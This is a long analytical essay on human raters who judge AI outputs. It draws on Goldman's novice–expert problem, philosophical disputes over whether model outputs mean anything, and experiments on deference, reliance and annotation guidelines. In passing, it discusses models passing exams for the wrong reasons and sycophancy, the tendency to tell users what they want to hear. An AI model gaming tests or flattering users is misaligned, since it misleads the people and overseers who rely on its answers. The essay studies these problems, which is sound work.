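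Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because they show that established experts were satisfied with someone's training. A model's nearest equivalent is probably an exam result. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), a survey of the field, cautions that models can pass tests for the wrong reasons. The training data may have contained the questions, or the model may exploit superficial patterns that correlate with the right answers. Passing an exam is therefore weaker evidence of skill for a model than for a lawyer.

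Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs to show how much interests can matter. Among studies with nonprofit sponsors, 38% reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is a comparable problem in models. Bell lists training on human feedback among the differences between AI systems and human testifiers, but thinks these differences don't affect how one should choose between systems. That conclusion seems hasty, because if developers train all the systems to win approval, their agreement is less reassuring. Goldman also notes that a bias shared by a whole field is particularly hard for novices to detect.

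Goldman thinks the best evidence may be an expert's track record. A novice may be able to check an expert's past answers even if she couldn't judge them when they were given. For example, in 2001 it took special knowledge to say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to tell.

This works less well for hearsay. A rater could wait to see whether the judge admits the statement, but the judge may admit Arthur's remark even though the model's sentence about an exception is false. To mark the answer correctly, the rater would have to follow the judge's reasons, so a lawyer will usually have to compile any useful record of a model's legal answers.

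A model with a long record of correct answers to new questions can be the expert, at least for someone deciding what to believe. Such a record is strong evidence of the skill Goldman has in mind, whether or not the model literally has beliefs. A layperson without a lawyer may well do better to believe such a model than to rely on her own reading of the rules, but it doesn't follow that her agreement with the model is a check on it.

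### Deferring to the system under review

Goldman proves a result about concurring experts that applies directly to raters. Let *T* mean that the sentence is true, *M* that the model produces it and *R* that the rater approves it. When a developer learns both *M* and *R*, the odds that the sentence is true should change by this factor:

[P(*M* | *T*) / P(*M* | not *T*)] × [P(*R* | *M* and *T*) / P(*R* | *M* and not *T*)]

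The first fraction measures the evidence provided by the model producing the sentence. The second measures what the rater adds, which is how much more likely she is to approve the sentence if it is true than if it is false. If she simply defers to the model, she is equally likely to approve it in both cases, so the second fraction is 1 and the developer learns nothing from her. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

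A reflector doesn't have to approve everything. Suppose again that 90 of a model's 100 sentences about hearsay are true, and that a rater approves 80% of them but rejects the others for reasons unrelated to the law. On average, she will approve 72 true sentences and eight false ones, so 90% of the sentences she approves are true, the same share as in the full set. Rejecting one sentence in five makes her look discerning, but an approval rate below 100% doesn't prove that a rater is checking.

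Suppose a lawyer reviews 90 true sentences and 10 false ones, and approves 95% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. On average, she approves 85.5 true sentences and two false ones, so about 98% of what she approves is true. She is 4.75 times as likely to approve a true sentence as a false one (0.95/0.20).

The lawyer can look at the model's answer before she forms her own view. Goldman allows that a second expert can start from the first one's reasons and still add evidence, for example by showing that objections the first expert overlooked fail. The lawyer's approval adds evidence only if she would have caught an error in the answer. If she signs because she trusts the model, she is a reflector too, even if she is well qualified.

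A source can also restore some information. If the rater has a lawyer's note explaining that Arthur's remark isn't hearsay, she will reject the model's sentence about it, which she might have approved without the note. Her fraction rises above 1 for errors the note covers and stays at 1 for the rest. If the model under review wrote the note, the note may well contain the same errors, and the rater may again add nothing.

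A track record can also help a rater decide which sentences to approve, if it distinguishes between types of sentence. If she knows only that 90% of the model's sentences are true, she has equally good reason to approve each of them. But suppose lawyers had found that 59 of 60 sentences restating the rules were true, compared with only 31 of 40 sentences applying the rules to a case. If new sentences follow the same pattern, a rater who approves only the restatements will approve a set that is about 98% true, without knowing any law. She will also reject 31 true sentences per hundred. All of her information about accuracy comes from the lawyers who compiled the record, and a program that could sort sentences into the two types would do just as well.

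Few raters are perfect reflectors. A rater who would reject a self-contradictory answer adds a little information about errors of that kind. But if she defers to the model on whether a particular statement is classified correctly, her approval is not evidence that the classification is correct.

### Whether a model's words have the experts' meaning

So far, we have treated the model's sentence as a claim about the law. Some philosophers deny that a model's output is a claim about anything. If they are right, it may be unclear what a rater is approving.

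Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) argue that externalism, the tradition to which Putnam and Burge belong, makes it surprisingly easy for words to refer. They imagine Luke, who has read one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which says that Peano proved arithmetic is incomplete. The sentence is false, since Gödel proved this, but Luke is still talking about Peano when he repeats it, because his use of the name traces back to Peano through other people's use of it. The words in a model's training text also have histories that connect them to things, and Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that this may be enough for the model's own words to refer.

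Ostertag objects, in the 2025 reply *Language Models and Externalism* (*Computational Linguistics*), that a word's history alone can't determine its reference. Water contains oxygen, so whenever people used "water" in the presence of H2O, they also used it in the presence of oxygen, and the history doesn't explain why the word refers to H2O and not to oxygen. Speakers' deference to chemists isn't enough to settle the reference either, because chemists use "water" differently in different situations, and something has to determine which of their uses count. Ostertag also points out that the philosopher Saul Kripke, whose account of names Mandelkern and Linzen draw on, required each new speaker to intend to use a name as the previous speaker did. It is an open question whether models have such intentions.

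The oxygen argument is a good objection to the view that history is sufficient for reference. But it applies equally to human speakers, so it can't show that models in particular lack whatever else is necessary. Ostertag accepts that if models can have the right intentions, or if reference doesn't require deference, nothing in principle prevents their words from referring.

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that model outputs have no meaning because a speaker's intentions determine what her words mean on a given occasion, and models lack the necessary intentions. If a person says "A bat is stuck in the window," she is talking about an animal or about sports equipment, depending on which she meant. When a model produces the sentence, they think no fact determines which it is about. They note that a model encodes "bat" as the same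 vector, or list of numbers, in either case.

This last point is true only of the first step of processing. Millière and Buckner explain that a model starts with a generic vector for each piece of text and then repeatedly adjusts it based on the surrounding words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that even the adjusted vector contains no information about actual bats. They also imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings. A model trained on statistically identical text from that community would plausibly end up exactly the same, so they conclude that its outputs aren't sensitive to what words mean. An externalist can accept the example but reject that conclusion, because Oscar and his duplicate on Twin Earth are also exactly alike inside, and Putnam concluded that their words had different meanings, not that they had none.

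Millière and Buckner describe several positions that don't require models to have intentions like ours for their words to have meaning. Koch argues that models' design substitutes for the missing intentions, because developers build them to reproduce existing patterns of use. Pepp holds that mechanical repetition can be enough to pass on reference. Borg thinks that a model's words get their content through semantic deference to the community. According to Millière and Buckner, the dispute depends crucially on which background theory of how words get their meaning is assumed, so tests of what models can do are unlikely to settle it on their own.

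Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, defends the middle position that models can use words meaningfully, but only as what the philosopher Gareth Evans called consumers of a name. Evans distinguished consumers, who rely on shared information about the thing named, as everyone now does with "Aristotle", from producers, who deal with the thing directly and keep that information up to date. If the distinction extends to legal terms, judges and lawyers are the producers of "hearsay", and the lay rater who approves a model's use of the word is a consumer agreeing with another consumer.

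The circularity argument doesn't depend on who is right about reference, because it requires only that the model outputs a sentence that is true or false as lawyers would read it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can gain knowledge from models by treating the output as if a competent speaker had produced it. They call the meaning readers supply this way "ersatz meaning". When the rater reads the sentence about hearsay, she supplies the meaning she shares with lawyers. She therefore approves the same claim whether or not the model meant anything by it, and her grounds for approving it are no better either way.

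The dispute affects how people may rely on models. If outputs aren't assertions, they aren't testimony, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out. Burge's principle that people may accept what others present as true would then not apply to model outputs. A user would need evidence that the model is reliable, as she would for a measuring instrument.

Whether a model's words inherit their meaning from a community also affects what a reviewer should do with an ambiguous output. Suppose a model's sentence about hearsay doesn't indicate which country's law it describes. If the words do inherit their meaning, there may be a correct reading, which a reviewer could look for in the rest of the conversation. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, there is no correct reading to find, and someone has to choose one. A developer can avoid the problem by naming the jurisdiction in the instructions and asking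 raters to judge the sentence as a claim about that law.

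## Experiments on how ordinary speakers defer to experts

The argument about the hearsay rater assumes that ordinary speakers defer to experts about what some words apply to. Putnam offered this as a hypothesis, and psychologists have tested it since the 1980s, mostly with the names of plants, animals and household substances. Their results support a weaker version. People often follow experts, but many do so only some of the time, and a few also follow people with no relevant expertise. In the most useful experiments, researchers reverse an expert's verdict and check whether people's answers change with it. The same method can show how far a rater relies on a model.

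### Whom people would ask

Malt (1988), in *Three Kinds of Concepts?*, asked 40 students to imagine teaching the names of things to a visitor from another planet. In one scenario, they find a tree that seems halfway between an orange tree and a lemon tree. The students could say that they could tell which it was if they thought long enough, that they would have to ask an expert, or that the visitor could call it whichever he wanted. For natural kinds such as trees and fish, 30 of the 40 chose the expert in most of the scenarios. For artifacts, such as something halfway between a boat and a ship, 25 mostly chose "whichever you want".

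Malt's better-known 1990 study offered the same choice. *Deference and Essentialism in the Categorization of Chemical Kinds* (Braisby, 2003) gives its results as 75% for the expert with natural kinds and 63% for "whichever you want" with artifacts. The 1988 proportions were the same, so these figures probably count people rather than answers. If so, they don't mean that people would consult an expert about 75% of puzzling trees.

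Another of Malt's experiments included words closer to legal terms. She asked 24 students to rate how sensible sentences sounded on a scale from 1 to 7. Sentences that began "According to experts" averaged 5.5 with natural kinds such as "mineral" and 3.7 with artifacts such as "toy". They averaged 3.4 with four words that Malt expected people to be able to define: "orphan", "majority", "hole-in-one" and "stealing". Sentences that used "by definition" with those four words averaged 5.8.

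"Stealing" is the closest of these words to "hearsay", since the law defines both. If people think they already know the definitions of legal words, they will see less need for an expert than with an elm. However, Malt reports an average for the whole group, and "hearsay" sounds more technical than "stealing", so a rater might treat it more like "mineral".

Braisby points out that Malt's students could have asked the expert and then rejected the answer, so wanting to ask doesn't show that they would have deferred.

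### Reversing the verdict

Braisby therefore gave people the expert's answer. In the first of his three experiments in 2003, he looked for borderline cases. He asked 60 psychology students to imagine buying a bottle of water and then reading on the packaging that a new process had chemically transformed it, so the manufacturers had to give it a new formula. For half of the students, the liquid looked, felt, smelled and tasted like water, while for the rest something about it, such as the smell, was unusual. Similar stories dealt with salt, soap and vitamin C. In both versions, students accepted the product as water, salt, soap or vitamin C about half of the time.

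In the second experiment, 60 other students read the same stories with an added sentence stating that, according to most chemists, the liquid was or was not water. Each student judged each substance twice, once with each verdict, and Braisby told them to treat every story separately. Students gave an average of 3.0 "yes" answers out of four when the chemists said yes and 0.4 when the chemists said no.

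The third experiment, with another 60 students, replaced the chemists with shoppers. Braisby chose these groups by asking 30 other people to rate several occupations for knowledge of the substances and for trustworthiness. On a scale from 1 to 7, chemists scored 5.7 and shoppers 2.3. Students gave 1.9 "yes" answers on average when the shoppers said yes and 1.1 when they said no.

The averages combine very different patterns of response. Half of the students followed the chemists in both directions on all four substances. Six never changed their answers, and one always contradicted the chemists. The other 23 were inconsistent. Nearly all of them followed the chemists on about half the substances and stuck to one answer on the rest. Only nine students, or 15%, consistently followed the shoppers.

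Braisby concludes that deference to experts is limited. Reversing the chemists' verdict changed about 65% of the answers, while reversing the shoppers' verdict changed 20%, and he attributes only the 45-point difference to the chemists' expertise. This subtraction is reasonable if whatever made students follow the shoppers also affected them when they read about chemists. For example, a student who reads the same story twice with one word changed may guess that the experimenter expects a different answer. But some students may have had a better reason to follow the shoppers, since what most shoppers call "soap" is fairly good evidence of what the word means in a shop.

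Braisby (2001), in *Deference in Categorisation*, had already used the method with genetically modified apples, potatoes, salmon and chickens. Ninety students read biologists' verdicts and 62 read shoppers' verdicts. Some read only that the food was genetically modified. Others read that about half of its genetic material came from within the same broader group, such as other fish for salmon, or from outside it. The table combines both studies and shows the percentage of "yes" answers under each verdict.

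| Product | Experts say yes | Experts say no | Difference | Shoppers say yes | Shoppers say no | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemically transformed substance | 75 | 10 | 65 | 47.5 | 27.5 | 20 |
| Genetically modified food | 87.5 | 24.4 | 63.1 | 86.4 | 63.6 | 22.8 |
| Half of genes from the same group | 85.8 | 23.3 | 62.5 | 71.3 | 45.0 | 26.3 |
| Half of genes from outside the group | 62.9 | 27.3 | 35.6 | 44.3 | 31.2 | 13.1 |

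The row for genetically modified food shows why the reversal is necessary. Students who received no verdict said that a modified apple was an apple 96% of the time. When biologists said it was an apple, students agreed 87.5% of the time, but this high rate is not evidence of deference because it is no higher than the rate without a verdict. The biologists' influence was visible only when they said that the modified apple was not an apple.

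People also resisted experts who contradicted their own view of the case. Only 62.9% of answers accepted a salmon with half its genes from animals other than fish, even though the biologists had. One student commented that biologists don't define the apples people eat, and that taste and appearance to ordinary eaters are what count. Another would accept biologists' word that something was a fruit but not that it wasn't.

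It is less clear what kind of deference these students showed. A student who learned that chemists still called the liquid water may have let the chemists decide how the word "water" applies, which is semantic deference. Or she may have inferred that the chemical change was minor, which is epistemic deference about the liquid. Reversing the chemists' verdict changes her answer in both cases, so that change doesn't show which kind of deference she used.

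*Using semantic deference to test an extension of indexical externalism* describes a survey that makes finer distinctions between kinds of deference. Participants first judge a statement such as "An emu is a bird". They then learn either how the community uses the word, what experts say, or that future discoveries have excluded some animals now thought to be birds. The researchers compare which of these leads participants to revise the statement. The survey also includes "contract", which would help show whether people treat legal words like the names of animals. The researchers described the survey before they had results.

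The distinction matters less for a rating project than it does in philosophy. Whether a rater relies on a model to define hearsay or to classify a particular statement, the rater gives the model's own verdict back to the developer.

### Rejecting Putnam's verdict on Twin Earth

The student who said that biologists don't define the apple we eat may have been using "apple" in a sense that genetics doesn't settle. She probably wasn't claiming to know more about genetics than biologists do. In *Water is and is not H2O*, Tobia, Newman and Knobe found that most people recognize more than one sense of such words.

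The analysis covered the 391 of 600 online participants who passed two comprehension checks. Some participants read about the liquid on Twin Earth that looks and behaves like water but isn't H2O. Only 25% chose Putnam's answer, that the liquid isn't water, and 21% said that it is. The remaining 54% said that there is a sense in which it is water but also a sense in which it is "not truly water at all". For a substance that only looked like gold, 68% chose the equivalent statement. When the liquid neither looked like water nor was drinkable, 81% said simply that it wasn't water.

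The longer statement began its second half with "ultimately, if you think about what it really means to be water", which may have encouraged people to choose it. In a second experiment, 182 people rated their agreement with each half separately on a scale from 1 to 7. For things that looked right but had the wrong inner structure, they gave an average of 4.73 to the half saying that the thing belonged to the kind in one sense, and 4.39 to the half saying that in another sense it truly didn't. Both averages are only slightly above the midpoint of 4, so people seem to accept the two senses without much conviction.

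Hidden structure also doesn't explain how people use "water" on Earth. Tobia and colleagues cite a 1994 study by Malt in which people estimated that tea was 91% H2O and salt water 83%, although tea presumably isn't called water. They also report that people give more weight to hidden structure when the context is scientific.

These results count against Putnam's claim that "water" applies only to H2O, at least as a description of how most people use the word. They weaken the argument about raters less, because it requires only a technical sense that lay speakers recognize but can't apply for themselves. In the first experiment, 79% of those who read about the water-like liquid accepted some sense in which it isn't water, and they need a chemist to apply the word in that sense. "Admissible under an exception to the hearsay rule" clearly has to be understood in a technical sense of this kind.

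### Mistaking other people's knowledge for one's own

In *Overestimation of knowledge about word meanings* (2014), Kominsky and Keil found that people overestimate how well they know what words mean because they underestimate how much they rely on outside sources to determine exactly what the words refer to. They call this the "Misplaced Meaning" effect. Raters may therefore not recognize which words they can't apply, so a developer can't count on them to skip sentences that contain those words.

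The first two of their four studies found the effect consistently in children and adults, and more strongly in young children. The third showed that adults know outside knowledge is available, and this awareness may be related to the strength of the effect. In the fourth, adults judged their own knowledge accurately on a different task about language, so general overconfidence can't explain the results.

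Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech may feel that she knows the difference because she knows that there is one and that a botanist could explain it. Similarly, a lay rater may know that there is a precise test for hearsay and mistake this for knowing the test. Asking raters whether they understand a word is therefore a poor way to select them. Giving them a few cases to classify, including one like Arthur's remark, would be better.

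*Cognitive Neuroscience Meets the Community of Knowledge* (Sloman, Patterson and Barbey, 2021) explains such errors more generally. It argues that much of what we say a person knows is in other people's heads, and that people often fail to notice where their own knowledge ends. For example, someone may say she knows how to get to Montreal when she knows only how to get to the airport and relies on the pilots to know the rest.

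*Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert economist opinion* (2020) summarizes a 2016 study by Sloman and Rabb. People rated their own understanding of a complex phenomenon higher when told that experts fully understood it than when told that experts didn't, even though they had learned nothing about how it worked. If the same thing happens when people rate AI outputs, a sentence such as "courts have long settled this point" could make a rater feel more competent to judge the rest of the answer.

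Sloman and colleagues also distinguish knowing where to find a piece of information, which they call having an "epistemic pointer", from having only a placeholder for it. A rater who knows that Rule 801 defines hearsay has a pointer and could look up the definition. A rater who knows only that lawyers have a rule about such things has something closer to a placeholder. They suspect that most of the knowledge people use takes this form. This usually does no harm, because the people who have the knowledge are also the ones who act on it, as when a pilot flies the traveler to Montreal. But a rater may have to judge the sentence herself, without the knowledge she needs.

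People also overestimate how similar their idea of a word is to other people's. *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* compared people's judgments about the similarities and features of things named by common nouns. It found that most of the people a speaker meets will have a measurably different concept from hers, and that speakers are largely unaware of this. According to Putnam and Burge, people with different ideas of elms can still refer to the same trees. But a developer who gives five raters a word without a definition can't assume that they all understand it the same way.

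### A reversal test for raters

Raters can't reliably report what they understand, so a developer has to infer it from their behavior. Braisby's method is easy to adapt for this. The developer chooses sentences that lawyers have already determined to be true or false, and shows each one to a rater with a verdict from the model, "accurate" or "inaccurate". The rater judges each sentence twice, some weeks apart, with the model's verdict reversed the second time. If her verdict changes with the model's, she is deferring to the model on that sentence.

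Suppose she judges 40 sentences in this way. On 26 of them, or 65%, she switches her verdict to match the model's. She marks eight accurate and four inaccurate regardless of the model's verdict, and she contradicts the model both times on the other two.

If the developer doesn't want to show anyone the same sentence twice, half of the raters can see one version and half the other. No rater can then switch verdicts, but the developer can compare approval rates. Let *s* be the share of sentences on which verdicts would follow the model's answer, *c* the share on which they would contradict it, and *a* the share that raters would approve regardless. The approval rate is *s* + *a* when the model's answer is "accurate" and *c* + *a* when it is "inaccurate", so the difference is *s* − *c*. With the figures above, the rates are 85% and 25%, and the difference is 60 points, slightly less than *s*,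 which is 65%.

Guessing inflates the share of switched verdicts but not the difference. A rater who tosses a coin for each verdict will appear to follow the model on about a quarter of the sentences and to contradict it on another quarter. Her share of switched verdicts is about 25% even though the model has no influence on her, while the difference is about zero. Guessing can't explain the nine students who followed Braisby's shoppers on all four substances, since someone tossing a coin would do that only about once in 256 attempts.

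A rater who rarely switches her verdicts doesn't necessarily know the law. She may be right on nearly all the sentences where she ignores the model, or on about half of them, so the developer must also compare her verdicts with the lawyers'.

A high share can also be misleading if the model gives reasons but the test leaves them out. Suppose the model says that Arthur's remark isn't hearsay because a party is offering it only to show that he spoke English. The rater checks this reason against the text of Rule 801, sees that it is right and changes her mind. If the reversed version comes with a bad argument, she should reject it, and the test will correctly record that she doesn't defer. But if both versions show only the verdict, she has nothing to check and may follow the model both times. The test would then count her as a deferrer, although she would have judged for herself if she had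 seen the reasons.

The developer can tell these raters apart by keeping the verdict the same and changing the reasons. Suppose the model gives correct verdicts on 40 sentences, 20 with a sound reason and 20 with an irrelevant one. A rater who accepts 18 verdicts from the first set and 6 from the second is responding to the reasons. A rater who accepts 18 and 17 is responding to the verdict, or perhaps to the presence of any reason at all. The developer should repeat the comparison with wrong verdicts, because raters need to be able to reject reasons that are persuasive but unsound.

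### Counting over-reliance and under-reliance

The reversal test shows how much a model influences a rater, but not whether the influence helps. To find that out, the developer needs to know how well the rater does with and without the model.

Suppose a rater judges 100 sentences about hearsay, 90 true and 10 false. On her own, she correctly judges 70 of the true sentences and 6 of the false ones. The model marks all 100 as true. After seeing the model's answers, she correctly judges 86 of the true sentences but only 3 of the false ones.

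Over-reliance means doing worse with a model's help than without it on cases where the model is wrong. Here she catches three errors instead of six, a loss of 30 percentage points on the false sentences. Under-reliance means not accepting the model's verdict when it is right. She still rejects four of the 90 true sentences, or about 4%.

Her total score rises from 76 to 89, but she becomes less useful as a check because her approval is now weaker evidence that a sentence is true. She would also have scored 90 by accepting everything. On her own, she approved 78% of the true sentences and 40% of the false ones, so she was about 1.9 times as likely to approve a true sentence as a false one. With the model's marks in view, she approves 96% and 70%, and the ratio falls to about 1.4. This ratio is the second fraction in Goldman's result about concurring experts, which measures what a rater's approval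 adds to the model's.

Both measures can mislead when a rater knows nothing. If she approves everything that sounds legal, she catches no errors with or without the model. She shows no over-reliance, because she caught no errors alone, and no under-reliance either. If she guesses when working alone, she will catch about five of the ten errors, and if she then accepts all of the model's marks, she will catch none. That counts as severe over-reliance, although she caught the five only by guessing.

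In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), Schemmer and colleagues note that researchers use "appropriate reliance" to mean either a target that people reach or miss, or a matter of degree. They propose a two-part measure of degree, which requires the rater to give a verdict before seeing the model's and a final one afterward. "AI reliance" is the rate at which she adopts the model's verdict when she was wrong at first and the model was right. "Self-reliance" is the rate at which she keeps her own verdict when she was right at first and the model was wrong.

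Suppose the rater in the example works in this order and gets the same results. She initially misjudges 20 true sentences and corrects 16 of them, so her AI reliance is 80%. She initially judges six false sentences correctly and keeps her verdict on three of them, so her self-reliance is 50%.

Reporting the two numbers separately prevents a rater from scoring well by always following the model or always ignoring it, since she would get 100% on one part and 0% on the other. If she follows the model in a fixed share *p* of disagreements regardless of who is right, for example by tossing a coin, her scores would be about *p* and 1 − *p*, which add up to 100%. The example's scores add up to 130%, so the rater has some ability to tell when the model is right.

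The measure leaves out cases in which the rater and the model make the same mistake from the start, so the number of such cases doesn't affect the rater's scores. Four of the ten false sentences are of this kind. They may be the most important cases for a developer worried about errors that nobody notices.

It also does not show why a rater gives up a correct verdict. She may have found the model's reasons convincing, or she may still believe she was right but not dare to contradict a system she considers more knowledgeable. Better training in the law might help in the first case but would do little in the second. Requiring an initial verdict may also change the behavior the developer wants to measure, since a person who has committed to an answer may defend it more firmly than one who sees the model's answer first.

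## What raters take the words of their instructions to mean

A rater who knows the hearsay rule thoroughly can still give the wrong mark if she misunderstands the question. Rating instructions contain words such as "accurate", "helpful", "harmful" and "toxic". No profession defines "helpful", so she can't defer to experts on its meaning as she can defer to lawyers on "hearsay".

### Who fixes the meaning

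The meaning of a word in the instructions could come from the people who wrote the guidelines, from the rater's own usage or from the majority of raters. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue that developers should choose explicitly between the guidelines and the rater's own view. In what they call prescriptive annotation, raters apply the standard in the guidelines whether or not they agree with it. A social media company needs this if it wants a model to enforce its content policy. In descriptive annotation, raters give their own views, as in a survey. Many projects don't make this choice, and their data neither record people's beliefs clearly nor reflect a single standard.

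*Safe RLHF* (2023) describes a mostly prescriptive set-up, in which crowdworkers labeled answers as harmful or harmless after considering 14 predefined categories of harm. An instruction to a model acting as judge, printed in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), is harder to classify. The model must use its "overall judgement", but also consider whether the response is offensive or discriminatory, helps with a dangerous or illegal act, or gives sensitive advice without care. The instruction doesn't specify whether a response that passes all these tests can still be harmful. Under another instruction in the same paper, the judge must predict which of two answers Reddit readers are more likely to upvote. The correct choice is the one most of those readers prefer, and the judge can be wrong about which that is.

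More often, developers apply majority rule afterward, when they combine several raters' marks into one label. If the question was about the law, the majority's answer is evidence and may be mistaken. If the question asked for each rater's own view, developers keep the majority's view and discard the rest.

Röttger and colleagues tested how much the instructions matter. They randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had everyone label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group said whether they personally felt a post was hateful. A second group received detailed guidelines and said whether the post met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question with only a short definition. Agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.20 among people giving their own views and 0.78 among those with detailed guidelines, where 1 is perfect agreement.

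The group with the short definition reached only 0.15. Its members gave the same label 72.5% of the time, but chance alone would have produced about 68%, because one label was much more common than the other. They also disagreed about much the same posts as the people giving personal opinions, so they probably relied on their own ideas of hate speech. A developer who gives raters a one-sentence definition of "harmful" may therefore be collecting their personal opinions without knowing it.

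### Whether guidelines can replace an expert

Detailed guidelines do part of an expert's job by defining how a word applies in cases raters couldn't otherwise decide. Raters who follow them defer to whoever wrote them. However, the Twitter experiment measured only whether raters agreed with each other, not whether they applied the guidelines as the writers intended.

Unlike a set of guidelines, an expert can also answer questions about a case that nobody foresaw. Röttger and colleagues accept that no guidelines will cover every case, since even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. Adding more pages helps only if raters have the time and training to use them. The guidelines for Facebook's moderators, which a whistleblower shared in 2021, ran to 300 pages. When the guidelines don't cover a case, a rater has to use her own judgment, unless she can ask the guideline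 writers for a ruling. A project that offers such rulings comes closer to Putnam's example, in which the owner of a ring can ask someone who knows how to test gold.

Raters with the same definition may apply it differently depending on the question they are asked. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four simple rules about office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. An object broke a rule if it had any of three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. Some participants never saw the rule and only said which features were present. Others saw the rule, said whether the object broke it, and then picked the features that justified their answer. For each rule, 20 people in each condition judged each of 2,000 pictures or comments.

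The two methods should have found the same number of violations, but people who saw the rule found fewer. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. For 11 of the 12 features, people who saw the rule were also less likely to report the feature. The difference remained when the other participants were told what kind of setting the features mattered for. Perhaps people are more willing to call a dog "large" when the label has no consequences than when the building doesn't allow large dogs, though the experiment can't establish the reason.

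Balagopalan and colleagues also found that models trained on the feature labels reported more violations than people who judged the rule directly. An AI developer could overcount violations in the same way by asking raters whether an answer "gives medical advice without a warning" and counting every "yes" as a violation of its safety policy. Raters asked whether the answer violated the policy would probably find fewer violations, even though the policy forbids giving medical advice without a warning.

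### Differences that people don't notice

A rater who assumes that everyone uses a word as she does has no reason to ask what it means. *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* measured this assumption for words much simpler than "harmful". In one experiment, 1,799 people each compared a single animal or American politician with pairs of others, for example by saying whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. People gave the same answer 88% of the time when a question was repeated, so they weren't just guessing, but two people chosen at random agreed only about half the time.

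From the patterns in participants' answers, the researchers estimated that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty measurably different variants of meaning in the population. The chance that two people share a variant ranged from 14% to 70% for animals and from 13% to 33% for politicians. When asked how many people out of 100 would agree with each answer, participants typically guessed about two thirds, even for answers almost nobody else gave.

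These differences may not matter much for "finch", since an ornithologist can settle doubtful cases, but there is no comparable expert on what counts as "helpful". If one rater cares more about brevity and another about completeness, they will score the same answer differently, and each will probably expect most other raters to agree with her.

### When a rater would accept more than one answer

A single rater may also think two different ratings of the same item are reasonable. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* attributes this to ambiguity, where an instruction gives too little context to show what the speaker intended, and vagueness, where it uses a poorly defined concept such as "stereotype". Most rating forms still require one answer. *Safe RLHF*, for instance, records every response as either +1 for harmful or −1 for harmless.

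Suppose a chatbot explains how to fast for three days without mentioning any risks, and ten raters judge whether the answer is harmful. A rater's response set contains every rating she considers reasonable. Two raters' sets contain only "yes", three contain only "no", and five contain both. If those five all choose "no" when the form allows only one answer, the developer records two votes for "yes" and eight for "no". The average is 20% and the majority label is "not harmful", even though 70% of the raters consider "yes" a reasonable answer.

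The developer can't recover the 70% from the votes, because a group in which two people accept only "yes" and eight accept only "no" would vote the same way. The developer also needs *β*, the probability that a rater who chose "no" would also have accepted "yes". If a share *p* of raters chose "yes", the share who would accept it is *p* + *β*(1 − *p*). In the original group, *β* is 5/8, so the share is 0.2 + 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.7. In the other group, *β* is 0, so the share is 0.2.

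This causes trouble when a developer uses human ratings to choose a model as an automated judge. Suppose the developer wants to block any output that at least half of the raters could reasonably call harmful. The developer compares two candidates by asking each the same question many times. Judge A accepts the same replies as the human raters but chooses "yes" whenever it would accept both "yes" and "no." Judge B never accepts both.

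| | Chooses "yes" if only one answer is allowed | Accepts "yes" as reasonable | Answer blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 20% | 70% | Yes |
| Judge A | 70% | 70% | Yes |
| Judge B | 20% | 20% | No |

If the developer compares single answers, Judge B matches the raters perfectly and Judge A looks poor, even though only Judge A makes the decision the developer wanted.

Researchers tested this on 11 rating tasks with commercial models as judges. Judges chosen by comparing single answers performed as much as 31% worse than judges chosen by comparing response sets. The models also differed widely in how they handled such cases, with estimates of *β* ranging from 0.1 to 0.53 on a task about the fluency of summaries. Collecting both kinds of rating for only 100 items worked almost as well as having complete response sets.

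But the researchers didn't have response sets from people, so they assumed a range of values of *β* for human raters. The best single-answer measure did nearly as well as theirs until *β* reached about 0.2 or 0.3. How much a developer loses in practice therefore depends on how often real raters would accept both answers. A developer can reduce the problem by defining a "maybe" option or by telling raters which way to decide when in doubt.

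### Whether models follow the definition they receive

Developers who use a model as a rater also need to know whose meaning of "toxic" it applies. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels*, give the example "you are awful at this". This might count as toxic in an online game because it insults another player, but it might not under a definition of hate speech, since it doesn't target a protected group.

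The same three researchers tested nine models in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026), using five collections of messages that human raters had labeled under different definitions. Given only the name of the task, the models matched the human labels 80.3% of the time on average. Adding each collection's own definition raised this to 82.0%. Definitions, examples and automatically improved prompts together corrected only 34.8% of the models' initial errors, and 20.8% of the errors made with more than 90% confidence.

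These results suggest that the models partly kept their own concepts. Models also did better on a collection when their own explanation of the concept was closer to the collection's definition. But the definitions they were given still affected their labels. When the researchers supplied definitions from other collections, narrow ones led the models to label too few messages as toxic, by 7 to 12 percentage points, and broad ones led them to label too many, by 9 to 13 points. The models' average confidence stayed between 85% and 91% whether or not the definition suited the task, so a developer can't use it to detect a wrong definition in the instructions.

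The low correction rate may overstate how often the models ignored the stated definitions, because the human raters may not have followed those definitions either. If raters mislabeled a message and a model applied the definition correctly, the model's answer would count as an error that the definition had failed to correct. One borrowed definition of hate speech produced 82.6% accuracy, slightly higher than the collections' own definitions did, which supports this doubt. The models, which include Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o-mini, are also well behind today's best, and newer models may follow definitions more closely.

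### "Hearsay", "helpful" and "harmful"

An expert can correct a rater's use of some words but not others. One test is whether the guidelines themselves could be wrong about what a word applies to.

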